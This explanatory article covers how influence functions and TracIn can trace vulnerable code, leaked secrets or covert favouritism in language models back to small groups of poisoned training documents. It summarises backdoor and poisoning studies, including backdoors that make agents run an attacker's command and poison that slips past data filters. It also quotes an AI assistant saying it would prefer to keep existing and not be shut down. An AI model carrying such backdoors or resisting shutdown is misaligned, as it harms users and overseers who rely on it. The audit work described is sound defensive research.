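# Using influence functions to find small groups of training documents behind security failures in AI models

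## Why a few training documents can matter for security

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model's output would change if one of its training documents had been given more weight in training or been left out. It is a method of training data attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to a given model behaviour. An auditor who finds a model writing unsafe code or revealing information it should withhold can use these estimates to check whether a small group of documents accounts for an unusually large share of that output. If so, someone may have planted those documents.

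CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a real case of the kind that raises this question. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that anyone can download. With a neutral instruction, the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instruction added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, although the location had no bearing on the tasks. (A second language model graded the code. On 85 responses that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.)

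CrowdStrike does not know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code, and suggests that the behavior may be a side effect of political training, an instance of what researchers call emergent misalignment. But the results could also come from a few dozen insecure code samples in the training data that happened to mention Tibet, or from samples that someone planted. All of these causes could produce the same outputs, so an auditor cannot distinguish them by running more tests on the model and has to examine the training data.

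### How a document leaves its mark on a model

A language model is a very large function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion of them. The function takes in text, cut into words and pieces of words (tokens), and returns a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really come next in the training documents get higher probabilities. The loss measures how far the model still is from that. For a document $z$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and parameters $\theta$, it is

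$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the model gives the actual text a low probability.

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. In its simplest form, a training step computes this gradient on a small batch of documents and moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each document therefore changes the parameters, usually very slightly, and the finished model is the result of an enormous number of these changes. The weights don't record which document caused which change, so attribution methods have to estimate it.

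Developers first pretrain a model on a very large amount of text, most of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. "Post-training" means all training after pretraining.

Poisoning means deliberately placing or altering training documents to change what a model does. It can happen in pretraining, since anyone can put up a web page, or in fine-tuning, since developers often buy that data from outside contractors. A backdoor is behaviour, usually installed by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the testers don't know the trigger. A target is an input for which the attacker wants to change the model's output. For a backdoor, every prompt containing the trigger is a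 target.

The outputs that matter most here are vulnerable code, leaked secrets, compliance with requests that the model should refuse, and hidden favouring of one party, such as a company or a politician. Someone could gain by causing any of these, but each can also arise by accident. This is already a concern for coding agents, which run commands as well as write them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security research publication, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

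### The 250-document study

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, often 0.1%. If so, the danger should shrink as models grow, because that share of a large model's data is an impractical amount of text to supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

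The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 resulting configurations three times, for 72 models in all.

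The researchers chose a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when it sees the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic explains in its account of the work that this behavior can be measured right after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that produces vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after the model is fine-tuned for code. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable the text is per token. An increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any model size.

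Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, about one in every 600,000 documents in the largest model's training data was poisoned.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more worrying behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

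The figure of 250 documents may not hold in other settings. The pretraining result concerns a very simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The study also did not put its models through realistic post-training, and in a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned the models into command-line agents with clean post-training. The backdoor, which made the agent issue an attacker's command, survived. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, about half a million documents, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the well-known figure of 250, the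 rate was only 1.4%, though they tested this number only with the weaker trigger and in a single training run. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Phantom Transfer* by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), the poisoned share of the data mattered, not the absolute count.

An auditor therefore has no fixed number of documents to look for. The robust finding is that the responsible group can be a tiny fraction of the training data, too small to show up in any summary of its contents.

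### Why reading the documents may not find the cause

The obvious defence is to check the training documents, by hand or with a program, and remove the bad ones. Such a filter is measured by its precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, and its recall, the share of poisoned documents that it flags. When a small number of documents is enough to do damage, a filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents can still fail, because it leaves 250 behind. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall.

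Worse, poisoned documents can look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies poisoned contributions to a shared fine-tuning dataset that make the finished model leak proprietary data. It tested three anomalous-text detectors and a language model that judged quality. The researchers set the cutoff to flag 2% of the examples, in line with the share that was poisoned. The poisoned examples read like ordinary, on-topic questions and answers, and in most configurations the filters found none of them.

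In "subliminal learning", training data passes on a trait even though a perfect reader might find no sign of it in the text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The new model gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered to keep only correct and harmless ones, had a similar effect (about 8%, against under 1% for controls). Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report in *Subliminal Learning*, an earlier summary of the research, that neither language-model classifiers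 nor their own reading of many examples reliably revealed the hidden trait.

The effect has limits, and its scope is disputed. It appeared only when the model that wrote the data and the model that learned from it started from the same or closely matched weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Some of the most reliable demonstrations used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. But *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the effect in ordinary paraphrased prose. A model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points after training on paraphrases of unrelated text, and by 18 points when the text contradicted the preference. This preference is a toy example, but Draganov and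 colleagues tested eleven dataset-only defences against a related form of poisoning, and none reliably removed it. They recommend adding audits of the trained model's internals.

Cloud and colleagues explain their finding with a proof about two models that start from the same weights. If one model takes a small training step and the other then takes a small enough step toward imitating its outputs, on any text, the second model will not move away from the first and will almost always move closer to it. The harm here is passed on through the gradients and depends little on what the text means. Influence functions also work on gradients, so they at least measure the right kind of quantity, though they may still find nothing.

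Reading a random sample of the training data is cheap and sometimes exposes the poison. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied models with a secret loyalty, which covertly favoured one politician. The researchers drew 100 random conversations from each of several fine-tuning datasets and had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt gave no hint of what to look for. In the dataset with 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. Finding one poisoned conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

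These figures measure precision and are based on very small counts. The study doesn't report recall, but 100 random conversations from the 12.5% dataset should contain about twelve poisoned ones, so a rough guess is that the top rating caught 40% of them. The poisoned conversations also contained openly harmful advice that the monitor could detect, and Lamerton and Roger warn that better-disguised data might evade it. Even a poisoning rate of 3% is far higher than 0.00016%, and a random sample of 100 documents from the largest dataset in the 250-document study would almost certainly contain no poison. It therefore makes sense to read a sample first and use attribution when reading turns up nothing or there is far too much to read.

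### What an audit takes in and what it returns

An influence-function audit requires the model's weights, its training data, and at least one output to explain, so most outsiders can't do one. CrowdStrike could download DeepSeek-R1's weights, but a full audit would also require the documents the model was trained on.

The auditor first reduces the output to a single number, the measurement. For vulnerable code, this might be the log-probability that the model assigns to the vulnerable completion. The attribution method then gives every training document an influence score, which estimates how much that document raised or lowered the measurement. The auditor ranks the documents by score. If those near the top resemble each other or come from one source, they form a suspected cluster. The ranking is only a hypothesis until the auditor removes the cluster, retrains the model and checks whether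 the output changes.

In the Tibet case, an auditor might find that a handful of code samples have far more influence than anything else, and would then want to know who wrote them. The auditor might instead find influence spread thinly over thousands of political texts, which would favour CrowdStrike's own explanation. Concentrated influence would not prove intent, since a bad tutorial that many websites have copied could produce much the same result.

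Researchers test such rankings by planting poisoned documents and checking where they rank. Precision and recall depend on how far down the list the auditor reads, so researchers often report a figure for the whole ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average of the precision values calculated from the top of the list down to each poisoned document. A perfect ranking also scores 1 on this measure, but a random one scores close to zero when poisoned documents are rare.

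The difference matters a great deal for rare poison. Take 10,000 documents, of which 10 are poisoned:

| Where the 10 poisoned documents rank | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st to 10th | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 11th to 20th | 0.999 | 0.33 |
| 101st to 110th | 0.990 | 0.05 |
| At random | about 0.5 | about 0.002 |

In the third row, an auditor who reads the first 100 documents finds no poison, yet the AUROC is still 0.99 because those 100 documents are only 1% of all the clean ones. AUPRC instead compares them with the 10 poisoned documents, so it reflects much more closely what the auditor finds when reading down the list.

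## Estimating how one document changes a chosen output

The direct way to measure how a document affects a model's output is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the outputs. The difference is called the leave-one-out effect. Each document needs its own training run, so nobody can measure the effect this way for every document used to train a large language model. An influence function estimates it from the trained model, without retraining.

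The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a few unusual observations can distort a result. Louis Jaeckel described a close relative of the influence function, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972, and Frank Hampel set out the influence function itself in 1974. From 1977, Dennis Cook developed related measures for finding the observations that most affect a regression. Their datasets were small. In 1980, for example, Cook and Sanford Weisberg used one with 24 observations and a model with 10 parameters.

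Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern machine learning. In one test, they used it to trace a model's error to a few training examples. They trained a simple model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would soon return to hospital, but kept only four of the 24 children in the data, three of whom had returned. The model misjudged many children. The cause was not apparent from its parameters, since 14 of the 127 patient features had larger weights than the one marking a child. But when Koh and Liang scored the training patients for their influence on one of these errors, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

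### Deriving the formula

Suppose training on $n$ documents $z_1,\dots,z_n$ has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[ R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) \right].$$

Each document has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ and $\epsilon = 1/n$ adds a second copy. Retraining would find $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ for one such value. The influence function instead gives the rate at which $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ changes with $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$, which is easier to calculate.

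At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

The left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ varies, which means that its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero:

$$\left[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)\right]\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

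At $\epsilon = 0$ the second term in the bracket disappears. The first is the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature around the trained parameters. Solving for the shift gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This vector has one entry per parameter, which for a language model means billions of numbers that are hard to interpret. The auditor cares only about the measurement, written here as $f(\theta)$. The chain rule turns the parameter shift into a change in $f$:

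$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This number is the influence score of document $z$. Removing the document changes $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$, and adding a second copy changes it by about $+\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$.

The factor on the right, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, is the document's own gradient. It is usually large when the model predicts the document badly and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes nearly certain of every token.

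The inverse Hessian adjusts this gradient for the rest of the training data. Curvature is high in directions where a small change to the parameters would greatly worsen the fit to many other documents, and low where it would barely affect that fit. If a document's gradient is equally large along a direction with curvature 10 and another with curvature 0.1, the formula moves the parameters 100 times as far along the second. This could help expose planted documents. Few clean documents contain a rare trigger phrase, so clean documents may do little to constrain the parameters that respond to it.

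Koh and Liang tested what this adjustment adds, using a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training data seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt. The full formula showed that many of the 7s also hurt. The model treated these 7s as very different from the test image, so training on them made it less likely to recognise that image as a 7.

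The remaining factor, $\nabla f$, is how much the measurement changes with each parameter. A document can shift the parameters a long way and still score zero if $f$ doesn't change in the direction they moved. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, leave this factor out and use the size of the shift, $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L\rVert$, as a sign that a piece of generated code is abnormal. This method doesn't need a suspect output, but it doesn't show which output the shift would change.

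The sign of a score depends on the convention. With the formula above, a positive score means that more weight on the document raises $f$. If $f$ is the log-probability of a vulnerable completion, the suspects are the documents with large positive scores. If $f$ is the loss on that completion, they are the ones with large negative scores. Some papers, including *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), drop the minus sign so that the score estimates the effect of removing the document. An auditor who mixes up these conventions will read the ranking from the wrong end and pick the documents that most reduced the probability of the vulnerable code.

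### A worked example

Suppose we fit a single parameter $\theta$ to ten numbers, nine 0s and one 10, using the loss $L(x,\theta) = \tfrac12 (x-\theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, $\hat\theta = 1$. How far would $\hat\theta$ move if we removed the 10?

The gradient of the loss on the 10 is $\hat\theta - 10 = -9$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every number, so the average is 1 as well and $H = 1$. The formula gives

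$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -1^{-1}\times(-9) = 9.$$

Removing one number out of ten means $\epsilon = -1/10$, so the predicted shift is $-0.9$ and the predicted fit is 0.1. The true fit to the remaining nine zeros is 0, a shift of $-1$.

The gap comes from the curvature. The formula uses the Hessian for all ten numbers, but removing the 10 also removes its share of the curvature, a tenth of the total. What remains is 0.9, and $-0.9/0.9 = -1$. In this example, the exact shift for any weight $\epsilon$ is

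$$\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta = \frac{9\epsilon}{1+\epsilon},$$

and the influence function replaces this curve with its tangent at zero, $9\epsilon$. The same thing happens in the general derivation. The term $\epsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)$ is the extra document's own curvature, and it disappeared when we set $\epsilon$ to zero. Adding a second 10 gives an error in the other direction: the formula predicts a shift of 0.9, but the mean of the eleven numbers is about 1.82, a shift of only 0.82.

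With a million numbers in place of ten, the same error would be one part in a million. The error can be much larger in models with many parameters, because a single document can supply much of the curvature in some direction even when the dataset is huge. If a document supplies 90% of the curvature in a direction and the loss is squared error, removing it shifts the parameters in that direction by ten times the estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that such estimates are often imprecise when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. This is a problem for an auditor because the estimate understates the effect of a document when the model learned something from that document alone.

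### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change in weight is small. The hospital model and the ten numbers meet the first two assumptions, but neural networks usually meet neither.

Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computing power or avoid overfitting. The gradient of the average loss is then not zero, so the equation at the start of the derivation doesn't hold. If training resumed, the parameters would keep moving even if no document's weight had changed.

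A large network also has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well. If an output depended only on the product of two parameters, the values 2 and 3 would give the same output as 1 and 6. Moving between such settings leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Before training reaches a minimum, the curvature in some directions can be negative. The formula then predicts that the parameters move the wrong way, and giving a document more weight appears to make the model fit it worse.

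On the third assumption, the weight of one document among millions is certainly small. A group of planted documents can be a larger change, and estimating their combined effect raises further problems.

### Damping

The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. The formula then contains $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This inverse exists as long as $\lambda$ outweighs any negative curvature. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ for moving away from the trained parameters. In the example with ten numbers, $\lambda = 1$ would halve the predicted shift to $-0.45$.

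Most recent work also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, $G$. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters. For the loss that language models use, $G$ never has negative curvature, so any positive $\lambda$ makes $G+\lambda I$ invertible. Writing $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training actually stopped, the score becomes

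$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

The researcher chooses $\lambda$, and the choice can change the ranking. In directions where the curvature is far below $\lambda$, the formula gives nearly the same weight to low and very low curvature, which may weaken the signal from a rare trigger. If $\lambda$ is far above all the curvatures, the Hessian has almost no effect, and the formula reduces to roughly the inner product of the two gradients divided by $\lambda$.

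### What the practical scores estimate

Researchers who compared such scores with the results of retraining often found poor agreement, and some concluded that influence functions are too fragile to use on neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources:

| Source | How the influence estimate differs from retraining |
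| --- | --- |
| Starting point | It starts from the finished model, while retraining starts again from the initial parameters |
| Damping | It penalises any move away from the finished parameters |
| Unfinished training | It leaves out the further progress that continued training would bring on all the data |
| Straight-line approximation | It follows the tangent instead of the true curve |
| Numerical solver | It uses an approximate inverse of the curvature matrix |

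In every neural network Bae and colleagues tested, the first three sources accounted for most of the disagreement. Unfinished training contributed most in a small transformer, the only language model they tested. In most of the networks, the last two sources were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues call only the last two "errors". They regard the other three as signs that influence functions estimate something different from what people had assumed.

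They then wrote that question down. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that solve

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\right].$$

The middle term gives document $z$ its extra weight, or takes weight away when $\epsilon$ is negative, and the last is the damping penalty. The first term takes the place of the training loss. It measures how far the model's predictions on the training documents have moved from those of the finished model. If $y$ stands for the model's raw outputs on document $i$, $y^s$ for those of the finished model and $\ell_i$ for the loss as a function of these outputs, then

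$$D_i = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top (y-y^s).$$

This quantity is the Bregman divergence. Subtracting the last term cancels the gradient that remains when training stops early. For a language model, minimising $D_i$ means training on the finished model's own predicted probabilities instead of the tokens that actually came next. The divergence and the penalty are never negative, and both are zero at $\theta^s$. The finished model therefore exactly minimises the new objective when $\epsilon = 0$, however early its training stopped.

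Differentiating the condition for this minimum, as before, gives the damped Gauss–Newton formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that this formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF but only approximates the influence for retraining. "Exact" refers to the rate of change at $\epsilon = 0$. Removing a whole document is a finite step, so the straight-line error from the ten numbers remains.

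Bae and colleagues tested influence estimates on five small networks that classify handwritten digits, removing 20 training images from each, one at a time. The predicted changes in test loss had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but only $-0.55$ to $0.45$ with retraining from scratch. An auditor cares about the order of the documents, and the rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, from 0.52 to 0.99.

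An influence score describes how the finished model would change if one document were given slightly more or less weight while the model's predictions on everything else stayed nearly fixed. In one respect this is better than retraining, which mixes the effect of the document with the effect of training for longer. But an auditor investigating a suspected backdoor also wants to know whether the model would have had the backdoor without certain documents, which depends on the whole course of training. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expect the method to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of the model's internal representations. They check how well their scores match the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), but leave open how well the PBRF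 captures what happened in training.

### TracIn: following the training run

Another approach is to look back at the training steps. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind, called TracIn. It doesn't require computing a Hessian, and the model doesn't have to be at a minimum of the loss.

Suppose step $t$ of training uses only document $z$ and moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. If the step is small, the measurement changes by about $-\eta_t\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. Adding up these changes over all the steps that used the document gives its score:

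$$\text{TracIn}_f(z) = -\sum_{t:\,z_t = z}\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

When a step uses a batch of $b$ documents, each document's term is divided by $b$. Pruthi and colleagues wrote the formula for the loss on a test example, and call documents that reduced this loss proponents and those that increased it opponents. If $f$ is the log-probability of a completion, its proponents have positive scores, as with the influence formula above.

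Unlike influence scores, TracIn scores divide up the change in $f$ that actually occurred during training. If training uses one document at a time and we use the exact change at each step instead of the approximation, the scores of all the documents add up to the total change in $f$ from the start of training to the end.

Calculating this sum would mean replaying the entire training run. In practice, researchers use checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals. With $k$ checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$,

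$$\text{TracInCP}_f(z) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\,\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_j).$$

The checkpoint version, TracInCP, ignores when the model saw each document. This can be an advantage, because identical documents then get the same score. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the original sum almost always gives them different scores, because training used them at different times.

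The choice of checkpoints matters a good deal. Gradients become tiny once the loss has levelled off, so late checkpoints add little. In a small digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the final checkpoint did. Pruthi and colleagues recommend sampling most often where the loss is falling fastest and avoiding the erratic first steps. They also mislabelled some images on purpose and used single checkpoints of an image classifier to find them. An early checkpoint found relatively many deer and frogs, and a later one found more trucks, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. A model might likewise learn a backdoor during a short stretch of training, and widely spaced checkpoints could miss most of it.

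Many researchers use only the last checkpoint, which reduces the method to GradDot, a plain inner product of two gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes a known weakness of such scores, which is that a few outlying documents have very large gradients and so appear influential for almost anything. Scaling each gradient to the same length reduces this problem, but the scores still lack the information in the Hessian. Influence functions use that information to give less weight to directions that affect the model broadly, which favours documents more specifically connected to the measurement.

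Pruthi and colleagues also see an advantage for TracIn when the data contains near-copies. Deleting one copy may change nothing, even though the copies matter together, whereas TracIn scores each copy by the training steps that used it. TracIn needs checkpoints from training, though, and auditors often have only a model's final weights. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step, so strictly the sum should change to match.

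*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traces vulnerable code to its training data by comparing code. It rules out gradient-based methods because developers don't keep the gradients from training. This objection is weaker than it seems, because anyone with the final weights and the documents can calculate the gradients for an influence score after training, though doing so takes a lot of computation.

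### Turning a security failure into a measurement

All of these formulas contain $\nabla f$, so $f$ must change smoothly with the parameters. This makes a security scanner's verdict unsuitable as $f$. A tiny change in the parameters nearly always leaves the verdict the same, so the gradient is zero, and when the verdict does change, it jumps. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for a language model's accuracy on a grammar test by using the probabilities behind the accuracy. A security auditor can likewise use the probabilities behind the verdict.

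The simplest measurement is the log-probability of the bad completion. For a prompt $x$ and a completion with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$,

$$f(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a user asks for a function that downloads a weather report. The model writes 200 tokens of ordinary Python, including the line `requests.get(url, verify=False)`. The last argument turns off the check that the server is genuine, so an attacker on the network could replace the report. Only a few of the tokens carry the flaw. The rest concern the weather, downloads and Python, and they supply most of the terms in the sum. The top-ranked documents are therefore likely to be other weather programs, nearly all of them harmless.

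An auditor can avoid this by writing a safe version of the same function and measuring the difference between the two log-probabilities. The tokens before the flaw are identical in both versions, so their terms cancel exactly, and most of what follows nearly cancels. Quinzan and colleagues define insecure code in the same spirit, as code with a weakness that a benign completion of the same task would not have. The influence formula is linear in $\nabla f$, so the score for the difference is simply the difference between the two scores. Here is how three training documents might compare, with invented numbers:

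| Training document | Influence on the vulnerable version | Influence on the safe version | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather tutorial that leaves the check on | 9.0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Forum thread about weather data, without code | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Payroll program that turns the check off | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

The payroll program comes last if we rank the three documents by the vulnerable version alone, even though it's the only one that could have taught the model the flaw. The other two rank higher because they share a topic and some wording with the prompt. Ranking by the difference moves the payroll program to first place.

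The safe version has to be one that the model might plausibly write. For `requests.get(url, verify=False)`, plain `requests.get(url)` is a better match than `requests.get(url, verify=True)`, because Python programmers rarely write `verify=True` when the certificate check is on by default. Comparing with `verify=True` would mostly measure the choice between "False" and "True" after the model has already written `verify=`, and could miss the documents that taught the model to add the argument at all.

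Gao and colleagues observe that malicious code is often a small fragment of a much longer file. A document's gradient is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, so a long file may score high because of tokens outside that fragment. An auditor can split the score by token, as Grosse and colleagues do, to find which lines to read.

Some of the tendency to rank passages highly because they share words with the query comes from the model rather than the measurement. Grosse and colleagues looked for pretraining text that influenced an AI assistant's reply that it would "prefer to continue existing" and did not want to be shut down. With a model of 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the exchange, but few were related in meaning, and one was about bishops in colonial America. With a model of 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared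 few words with the query but were about wanting to survive, including a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew. Tests on small models may therefore make the problem look worse than it is in large ones.

Every prompt carries some accidental detail, such as the weather in this example, and averaging over many prompts dilutes it. Dai and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, using 307 to 462 sentence pairs for each. Each pair contained a correct sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They averaged the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ over the pairs, where $m$ is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the logistic function. The gradient of this loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, so pairs that the model already gets right with confidence contribute little to it.

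They then set aside the training sentences that showed a phenomenon directly and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Those sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than randomly chosen ones did, yet retraining without them damaged the model's grammar more than retraining without a random group. So, at least for grammar, a careful measurement can find documents that matter without merely matching words.

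An auditor can also use averages to isolate a trigger. In CrowdStrike's Tibet case, the auditor could average the difference between vulnerable and safe code over prompts that mention Tibet, then subtract the same average over neutral prompts. Documents that teach insecure code in general should raise both averages, so their effects should largely cancel. The highest-ranked documents would then tend to be those that connect insecure code with Tibet.

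Some failures have no typical wording at all. A model can flatter its users or favour a politician in countless different sentences. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that scores based on a single example lean towards documents with similar wording, and they propose measuring something inside the model instead. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Certain directions in the space of these activations correspond to traits such as sycophancy. One way to find such a direction is to train a simple classifier, a linear probe, to recognise the trait from the activations. For a direction $v$ and the activations $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the measurement is the inner product

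$$f(\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta),$$

and the score estimates how much a document strengthened the trait when the model processes the text $x$.

The scores then depend on what the direction represents. If most of the insecure examples used to find it involve networks, it may represent network code more than insecurity, and the documents with the highest scores will be about networks. Sindlinger and colleagues raise the same concern about influence scores in general, noting that a document can score highly because of a feature that tends to occur alongside the one under investigation. A matched safe completion removes only those features that the safe and insecure versions share.

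## Making the computation affordable for language models

An auditor scores a document by multiplying the gradient of the measurement, the damped inverse Hessian and the document's own gradient. On a large language model, applying the inverse Hessian to the measurement's gradient and computing a gradient for every training document both take a lot of computation.

The order of multiplication matters. If the auditor first computes

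$$v = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f(\theta^s),$$

then each document's score is just the inner product $-v^\top\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$. The inverse Hessian comes in once per measurement instead of once per document.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, $G$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. A single gradient is manageable, since in 16-bit numbers it takes 14 GB, as much as the model itself. But the gradients of a million documents, only as many as in a large fine-tuning set, would take 14 petabytes.

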